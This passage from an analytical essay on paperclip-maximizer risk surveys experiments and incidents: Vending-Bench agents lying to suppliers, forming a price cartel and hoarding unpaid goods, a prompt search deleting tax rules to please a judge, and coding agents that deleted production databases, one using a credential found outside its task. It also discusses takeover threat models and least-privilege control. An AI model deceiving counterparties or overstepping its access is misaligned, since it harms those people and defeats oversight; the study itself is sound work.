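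The detailed figures suggest that agreement between the judges was worse than moderate. At ten of the sixteen checkpoints, the judges agreed on exactly the share of tasks that GPT-4o had cleared. For example, GPT-4o flagged 25% of answers after fine-tuning, and the judges agreed on 75%. The other checkpoints come within a few points of this pattern. The pattern would arise if Gemini had cleared nearly every answer at every stage. The average gap between the two judges' scores also fits that explanation, because it almost equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini's scores were close to zero. If so, the rise and fall reflect only GPT-4o's judgments, and the high agreement at the end confirms very little.

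Even with perfect judges, the test would rate only what the model writes, because the model has no real shutdown to evade or computer to hack. Some prompts also strongly encourage a bad answer. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and asks for its plans, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A high rate of bad answers shows that a model will write a manipulative plan when a prompt encourages it to, which is worth knowing about a system that may later get tools. It doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal or would carry out the plan. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. As the researchers say of the tasks on appearing aligned, a model may have stopped reasoning deceptively or may only have become less likely to state such reasoning.

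OLMo-3's checkable problems also differ from an agent's work. Breaking a rule, such as by cheating a supplier, does not help solve an equation, but it may raise the score of an agent with a long task and a set of tools. Evidence about agents has to come from settings where they take actions that have consequences for them.

### Agents that drift

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in about the simplest settings of this kind, where the model controlled a few numbers. At each of 100 steps, the model was given the current state, the rewards so far and the full history, and replied with how much to consume or harvest. Each model had ten trials in each of four simulations.

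In one simulation, both models mostly kept a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Another simulation was the same except that it had two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. The models often did well for a while and then began to push one quantity far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both near their targets for about forty steps, then added more and more to the second one and finished 227 units too high. In another, it consumed 20 units, then 25, then 30, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 at a time and was nearly 11,000 units over the target.

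A third simulation gave the model ten units a step to divide between two totals, with shrinking returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by giving 3 units to the first total and 7 to the second, shifted a little more to the first at nearly every step, and gave it everything from step 11. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. A hint in the instructions that balance was necessary helped, but did not prevent such failures. In the fourth simulation, which involved harvesting a renewable resource, Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini often took too little and fell into a repeating pattern.

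The agent that piled up 11,000 surplus units was not pursuing a higher score, though it looked like a small-scale paperclip maximizer. Pihlakas and Kuriakose designed the simulations so that exploiting them would bring no gain. Near the end of that trial, consuming 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the overshoot was about 110,000 points per step. An agent maximizing its total reward would have stopped at once.

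They suggest that the model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, since continuing a pattern is what it first learned to do. It may also fall back on an assumption that more is always better, or its training may have added separate rewards together in a way that favours maximising one of them. A long, repetitive task may also shift its internal state. The series 20, 25, 30, 35 fits the idea that the model is copying its own actions very well, because the most natural next number is 40. The shift towards one objective in the third simulation could have the same cause, with each split slightly more uneven than the last.

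The researchers show selected episodes and give no overall failure rates, and some trials went well throughout. Both models were small and are old by 2026 standards. Even so, the experiment shows that an agent can escalate steadily towards an absurd result without wanting that result, or anything else, in the way the paperclip story requires.

### Agents told to maximize

Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, gives agents a goal much closer to the one in the story. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes a simulated vending-machine business in which an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees over a very long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. Anthropic's real shop had similar problems later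 that year. According to Radio Royal, the model once promised to meet customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in February 2026 on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives an agent $500 and one simulated year and scores it on its final balance. The instruction began "Do whatever it takes" and asked for the largest possible bank balance. Futurism reported that the model averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, and that it formed a price cartel when it competed with other agents. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model also told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not, and misled suppliers about its purchase history.

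Behaviour varied among later Claude models. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found less price-fixing than in earlier Claude models and none of their deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. Some of this behaviour returned in Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model making a false claim about a cheaper competing distributor and planning to turn a rival into a dependent customer so that, in the model's words, "I control the supply chain". According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 while making up supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

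The September tests covered three newer models, with six solo runs each. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. None colluded with the others, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misrepresented terms suppliers had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

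Controlling a rival's supplies is an instrumental goal, and the final goal, increasing the balance of a simulated vending machine, is as trivial as making paperclips. This is the best evidence in this group of experiments that present agents resemble the maximizer. Its main weakness is that the agent was told to maximize. An agent told to do whatever it takes in a simulation may treat the task as a game in which bluffing is fair, as a person would in poker. Nobody was harmed, and success at a bluffing game is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a real supplier.

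Opus 4.8 took the same kind of test and mostly did not lie, so an agent's conduct depends on its training as well as the instruction. Something in Opus 4.8 appears to have worked like Thorstad's scruples about robbing banks. The model also earned much less than its predecessors, but this doesn't show that honesty reduces profits or that customers will end up buying less scrupulous agents. Opus 4.8 lost money partly because it fell for scam suppliers, which was a failure of competence, and Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers and still made less than Opus 5.

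### Consistent errors and scattered ones

The agents that melted down in 2025 and those that cheated their suppliers in 2026 failed in opposite ways. Hägele and Gema's study, with co-authors at Anthropic, tries to measure which kind of failure dominates. The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An agent's bias is how far its average result is from the right one, and its variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose an agent is asked to bring ten paperclips. If it always brings twelve, it has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. If it brings eight half the time and twelve the other half, it has no bias and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 1. The total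 error is 4 in both cases, but only in the first does the agent look as if it were pursuing a different goal.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, coding tasks, and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions require more reasoning. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

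As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became more scattered or stayed the same, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models from scratch to copy the steps of a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (scattered error). They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to keep aiming at it over many steps.

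Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They argue on theoretical grounds that systems that optimize one fixed objective make up a very small share of all the systems that could produce a series of actions. Thorstad's objection to counting possible agents applies here too, since companies train agents to pursue objectives.

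The measurements are harder to dismiss, but they come from tasks with a known right answer and, in the researchers' view, no serious flaw in the training objective. The researchers warn that where the objective is badly specified, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve, because greater capability removes the other kinds of error but does not fix the objective. Bostrom's factory is an example of a badly specified objective. The study is therefore good evidence against an agent spontaneously adopting a stable goal of its own, but much weaker evidence about an agent told to maximize the wrong thing.

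A flawed score can lead an agent to make the same error repeatedly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic search that kept rewriting an agent's instructions to improve its score from an AI judge. One test case had the wrong label, so the agent lost points for correctly flagging missing tax clauses. The search then deleted the tax compliance rules from the instructions. This raised the agent's score but made its work worse, and it would have failed to flag missing tax clauses in every later document. The agent itself didn't need to be a maximizer for this to happen, because the search did the maximizing.

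### What each kind of failure does

Suppose a thousand companies each have an agent free up disk space. If training rewarded the agent only for gigabytes freed, it might delete the backups at every company. If the agent instead usually works properly but deletes something vital in 2% of runs, about twenty companies lose data. The first fault does far more damage but is easier to find, because a single test run will reveal it if the tester checks the backups and not just the gigabytes freed. The second agent has about a 55% chance of getting through thirty test runs without a mistake.

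Erratic failures and steady pursuit of the wrong goal call for different precautions. In the hot-mess study, averaging several attempts reduced random error but not systematic error. A second copy of an agent can therefore catch a random mistake if it checks the plan before anything irreversible happens, but it will tend to share a systematic fault. Erratic failures also become more likely as tasks get longer, whereas steady pursuit of the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as the agent gets better at its job. An agent of the steady kind may come to treat people who try to stop it as obstacles and work around them, which an erratic agent doesn't do. Only steady pursuit could lead to anything like the paperclip story, but either kind of failure could wipe out a hospital's records.

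Real agents may pursue a goal consistently but vary in how they go about it. The vending agents of 2026 were fairly steady in seeking money, but their methods varied, with fake price histories in one case and unpaid goods in another. Such an agent could cause harm in most of its runs but in a different way each time, so a rule written after one incident would do little to prevent the next.

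## The difference between capability and superintelligence

The paperclip argument assumes that nobody can stop the agent, and we can't tell whether that is true from the agent's goals. A vending agent that lies to its suppliers in every run may still be easy to switch off. Whether people could stop an agent depends on how its abilities compare with theirs, including their ability to notice what it is doing and act together against it.

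### What superintelligence requires

A superintelligence must far exceed the best humans in virtually every field. A system that matches an average professional in all of them falls short, and so does one that writes brilliant code but predicts people's behavior poorly. A slight lead isn't enough either, since someone who loses 55 of every 100 games to a rival can still win a decisive one.

Chess gives "far exceeds" a precise meaning. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

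E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Equal players expect 0.5, and a player with an 800-point lead expects 0.99. A superintelligence would need a comparable lead in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, but hardly any of these fields has ratings. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which every degree is the same size. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. It therefore means little to say that a model is halfway to superintelligence. The definition can do without such a scale, because it only requires the system to beat the best people reliably in one field after another.

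Superintelligence is different from general competence and from autonomy, though people sometimes confuse them. General competence is the ability to do passable work in many fields, which an ordinary office worker has. Autonomy is how much a system does without human approval, and a thermostat has a lot of it.

A chess engine far exceeds the best humans in one field. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997. They have improved enormously without putting anyone in danger, and another thousand rating points wouldn't change that.

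An agent could find security flaws faster than the best human specialists and still have poor judgment. It might leave obvious traces in the logs, waste a rare exploit on a worthless target and fail to notice that an administrator has become suspicious. It could still do serious harm, such as wiping a company's databases in an afternoon. To take over, it would also have to keep what it had seized while people investigated, cut its connections and lied to it, and skill at breaking in doesn't give it that ability.

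A fast but mediocre agent running in a thousand copies is a harder case. If each copy independently has a 0.5% chance of breaking into a server, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.995^1000, which is more than 99%. Running many copies makes up for a lack of skill here because a successful login is easy to recognize. It doesn't help when there is no way to tell which copy is right. If each copy independently has a 40% chance of correctly predicting whether a rival will back down, a majority vote of the thousand is almost certain to be wrong.

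METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, draws a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* between solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems and completing a 1,000-hour task, which is much harder. Bostrom did allow that a large, well-organised group of minds could amount to a superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, describes a hypothetical million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working together at machine speed. The copies could recognise one another's good ideas, whereas a thousand mediocre agents might vote a good idea down.

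### How METR measures capability

METR also publishes the best-known measure of what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, and the agent itself is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it averages their successful times. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

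p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula shows why the 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h/4^(1/β). If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is just under ten minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has similar 50% and 80% horizons. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

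A model that succeeds half the time overall can still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A person who knew which tasks it always succeeded at could rely on it for those.

Horizons have grown very quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR had too few failures to tell where its limit lay. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities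 (again)*, adds that METR often had to estimate how long people would need for the longest tasks because it had not timed anyone doing them. Models also cheat, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this collection unreliable.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's reporting, the new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that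 GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human working week and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but a working week is about what one would expect given the 12-hour horizon in February.

The models did much worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress can be uneven even from one version to the next. In *AI #197*, thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model in early December, more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

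### Results from real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents on the company's own research. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

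Naam works out how long a task can be before success on such work falls below 80%. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to account for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from the people METR timed, who were skilled but new to the project. Naam reports that an expert who knows the field might be as much as ten times faster, so the same job counts as a much longer task on METR's scale. Accounting for this would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. Real work is also messier than a test. METR has found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and worse still when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

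An agent that fails at half its assignments may still be a dangerous intruder, because an intruder can often try again and needs to succeed only once. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber, its first model to reach that level. The rating is a reason to expect serious harm if such a model gets loose on real networks, but it covers only one field. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, though sceptical of extinction forecasts, accepts that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

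### Opponents and the physical world

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differed from real ones: a program scored every task, none involved other agents as partners or opponents, and very few punished mistakes. His overall verdict is too harsh, since OpenAI's figures from real work also roughly doubled in seven months. But the conditions missing from METR's tasks are the ones that matter most for superintelligence.

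An agent can usually try again after a careless move in a software test, but a careless move while seizing power would alert people who could stop it, for example by changing passwords. To succeed, it would have to work out what those people know, mislead them for months and recover from countermoves it had not foreseen. Even a year-long horizon on software tasks would not show that it could do this. Some of the vending-machine simulations include rival agents, but these are other models competing for sales, not people trying to stop the agent.

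METR's tasks also take place entirely on a computer. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a week-long time horizon on software tasks is little evidence of how long an agent could run a steel mill. How much an agent can do outside a test also depends on the access it has.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that debates about AI give too much weight to intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think the important quality is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that humans owe theirs to technology. People can use AI too, so they become more capable as it improves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that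 machines far outperform people at tasks where speed is decisive, such as chess. But they argue that chance limits how well anyone can do in many other areas, and that people are already close to that limit. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", because they think intelligence can't be measured on a single scale.

Defining superintelligence field by field largely answers the charge that the concept is incoherent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers the other objections by arguing that intelligence is necessary for power, though not sufficient, and that powerful people who aren't brilliant hire people who are. It also reasonably objects to comparing AI with "people acting with the help of AI", since any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. That comparison is reassuring only if a person directs the AI, and it makes little sense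 to call an agent that works alone for hours part of a team.

The essay's main evidence is the history of chess. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996, he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won that match 4–2 and lost the rematch a year later. Kasparov then promoted human-computer teams, arguing that they could beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped. The essay also uses protein structure prediction as an example of a field where speed wasn't the obstacle. Human efforts had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

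This history is a good reason not to say that machines will never pass the best humans in some field. But it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because no chess engine gained power over people by beating Kasparov. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also claims that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion, which matter more for power than chess does, have already proved false or soon will. A superintelligence would have to beat humans in nearly every other field too, and do so against people who knew what it was trying to do.

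After the incidents of summer 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underrated how unevenly AI improves and so how quickly it could become good at hacking. In a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson in May, they had already granted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a new technology. Their argument that change comes slowly is therefore much stronger for jobs than for crime.

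Kapoor and Narayanan still think that progress is gradual enough for people to respond. The misbehaving agents attracted wide publicity when, in the pair's judgment, they were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Kapoor and Narayanan say control methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, though more capable agents will need better ones. This is reasonable evidence about the agents of 2026, but weaker evidence that warnings will always come before serious harm, because an agent that hid its traces well might never be detected.

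### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data and are unreliable on others. In September 2026, he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence, a machine about as versatile as a person. OpenAI's figures largely support his point about reliability, since an agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks can't replace the researcher who assigns them. Unreliability also makes a plan for taking over the world less likely to succeed if it has many steps and no second chances, but it gives little protection against bounded harm, which an agent can cause by mistake.

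Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the magazine Alliancy reported in September. He holds that they learn from text and lack the working model of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. He has also argued that their errors compound. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of finishing n steps correctly is

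(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

That described early agents well. METR's 2025 post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. The longer tasks that agents could complete in 2026 show that this problem can be overcome, because an agent can correct its mistakes. If it finds and fixes 95% of them, the effective error rate falls to 0.05% per step, and the agent completes 500 steps about 78% of the time.

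An agent can correct a mistake only if something reveals it, such as a program crashing. In a negotiation or a long deception, the agent may not learn of its mistake until the other side has acted on it. This fits METR's November results, in which models did well when a program could check the answer and badly when the work needed judgment. The 2026 results have therefore weakened LeCun's argument as it applies to code and mathematics, but left it largely intact for the kind of planning a takeover would need.

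Whether language models can lead to superintelligence is a separate dispute that scores on today's tests can't settle. If LeCun is right, superintelligence may need a different kind of machine and take longer to build. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom didn't assume it would be a language model, so this dispute doesn't affect their claim about what it would do.

### Whether AI can build something more capable

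Most people who expect superintelligence soon don't claim that present models are close to it. They expect AI to speed up AI research until it produces much more capable systems. Cotra's experience with forecasting is a reason to take rapid progress seriously. In January 2026, she guessed that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people about 24 hours. By early March, she thought this guess was much too conservative, and METR's software tasks, which she ranked among the hardest available, were nearly too easy to be informative.

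In November, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reported that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Outsiders can't properly check the reported speedup because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

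Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, later progress depends on how hard the next improvements are. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each one makes research twice as fast. If they are all equally hard, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all later ones arrive within two years of the start. If each is three times as hard as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. METR's estimate concerns the speed of research at one company, and we can't tell from it which of these cases is closer to the truth.

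METR has also compared agents with people on a small AI research task, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models started from a highly optimised record and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend $2,500 on each 1% gain. Agents improved more for the money on small budgets, but people did better above a threshold that varied by model and was at most $3,300. METR published these results in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so newer models may do better.

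## How an agent's reach sets the scale of harm

Two companies can run the same model on the same kind of job and face very different risks because one agent has more reach than the other. If one company's agent can edit only a draft on a single laptop, the worst it can do is make somebody lose an afternoon's work. A similar mistake by an agent that can change the other company's payroll system could leave thousands of people without their wages.

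### What reach consists of

The most obvious parts of an agent's reach are what it can read, change, spend and contact. These parts combine. An agent that can read a customer's files but not alter them can still leak them if it can also send email. If one of the files contains a password, the agent may be able to change things that nobody meant it to touch. A stranger who can contact the agent may also be able to use its access by sending it instructions.

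An agent's speed and the number of copies running determine how far a mistake spreads before anyone intervenes. A clerk deleting the wrong accounts by hand might get through a few hundred before a colleague notices, while a program can delete every account in seconds. If a thousand companies use the same agent, they may all have the same accident in the same week.

The harm also depends on whether people can reverse what the agent did and how soon they notice it. A bank transfer that takes a day to go through gives someone a day to spot the error, but close supervision doesn't help when a deletion is instant and permanent.

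### Access that people give and access that agents gain

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, published *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses three terms to describe an AI system's situation: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

A system's *deployment context* is where it works and what it does there. A fault in an AI that transcribes old documents for an army matters far less than a fault in one that helps to select targets, though both work in a military setting. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. *Permissions* are its authorisations to use them. To publish posts on a social media site, for example, an agent needs both a connection to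 the site and permission to publish. Without that permission, it may still be able to read posts.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on these external factors because researchers disagree about which capabilities, and at what level, would let an AI system escape human control. A company can check which passwords an agent can use without settling that question. Stix and colleagues advise asking whether the task requires each affordance, working out every action the affordance makes possible, and granting only the permissions the task needs, a rule security engineers call *least privilege*. Affordances that lead to others deserve particular suspicion. For example, an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can give itself more computing power or more privileges.

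"Permission" can mean what an agent has been told it may do or what its access allows it to do. If a company tells an agent in writing not to delete anything, the agent can still disobey, unless its password doesn't work for deletions. Stix and colleagues describe an AI system that deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. They also describe OpenAI's agent Operator buying something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. Both agents had the technical means to act, and neither instructions nor training stopped them. Stix and colleagues put both cases in the mildest of their three classes of failure.

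An agent can also gain access by exploiting a flaw in a system or by using a credential it finds, such as a password left in an old file. Whoever left the password there technically gave the agent access, but without choosing to. Anyone estimating the possible damage has to count everything the agent could use, whether or not someone intended it to.

### Serious harm without intelligence

A program with enough reach can do serious harm without any intelligence. Two programs far simpler than an AI agent show this. One got its access by breaking in, and the other was given access by its owner.

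Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, on 2 November 1988. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to show how poor computer network security was and meant the worm to spread widely without disturbing anyone's work. It entered computers by exploiting two software bugs, by using a feature that let trusted users move between machines without a password, and by guessing passwords.

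Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris feared that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, so copies piled up and computers slowed down or crashed.

The United States General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1989 that the Morris worm had infected up to 6,000 computers. The court in Morris's case put the cost of dealing with it at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. The worm destroyed no files and took only processing time from each machine, so nearly all the harm came from how fast it spread and how many copies it made. With a friend's help, Morris anonymously sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

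The software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, used only the access that the firm had given it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described the failure in an October 2013 order. Knight had prepared new code for the system that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that turned this function on. The old function sent each order out as a series of smaller ones. After Knight stopped using it, the firm had moved the code that counted traded shares, so the function no longer received a signal when an order was complete.

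On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's system processed 212 small orders from retail customers, and the eighth server kept sending trades for them. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff could have caught the error, because the firm's computers sent them 97 emails mentioning it before the market opened. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and people generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, and the old function then started on those servers too.

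Neither program wanted anything, and Knight's was only filling routine orders, but the loss it caused was serious harm by any reasonable standard. A competent AI agent watching Knight's system could plausibly have read the 97 emails and raised the alarm. Greater capability can therefore prevent some accidents, but it can also make it easier for an agent to gain access that nobody gave it.

### Two deleted databases

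In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev gives a timeline of the evening in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Both then depended on Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists everything it manages in a state file.

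Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began recreating everything. He saw something was wrong, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and he didn't notice.

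The agent then said it would use Terraform's "destroy" command, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead. But the old list included the whole course platform, so the command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups.

He upgraded to a faster tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. Amazon's staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. The lasting loss was small, but for most of that day he didn't know whether the records of older courses were gone for good.

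Fortune (2026) traces the disaster to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but the agent also made a mistake when it swapped the lists and then ran a command whose effect depended on which list was in place. Its access was excessive, because it could delete the course platform while working on another site. There is no sign of specification gaming, since the agent was trying to do the clean-up that Grigorev had asked for.

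Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run commands that he should have checked. He was at the keyboard throughout, and he read the agent's message before the deletion and agreed with it. A person who approves an action without knowing what it will delete adds little protection, which is a problem for any plan that relies on human approval alone.

Two months later, PocketOS lost its database in a similar way, but this time the agent found part of its access itself. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April, he was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a test version of the live system,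 when it found credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

To do this, it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and Railway's backups of it, so PocketOS lost both. Its most recent other copy was three months old.

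The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When he published his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it would get the data back.

Railway's Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the database and all of PocketOS's data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. The three months of records survived, so the harm to PocketOS and its customers was a very bad weekend with a lot of emergency work.

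Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad permissions. Crane says that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, but that the process for creating one didn't make this option obvious. Either way, this token could do far more than manage domains. Railway's website also gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

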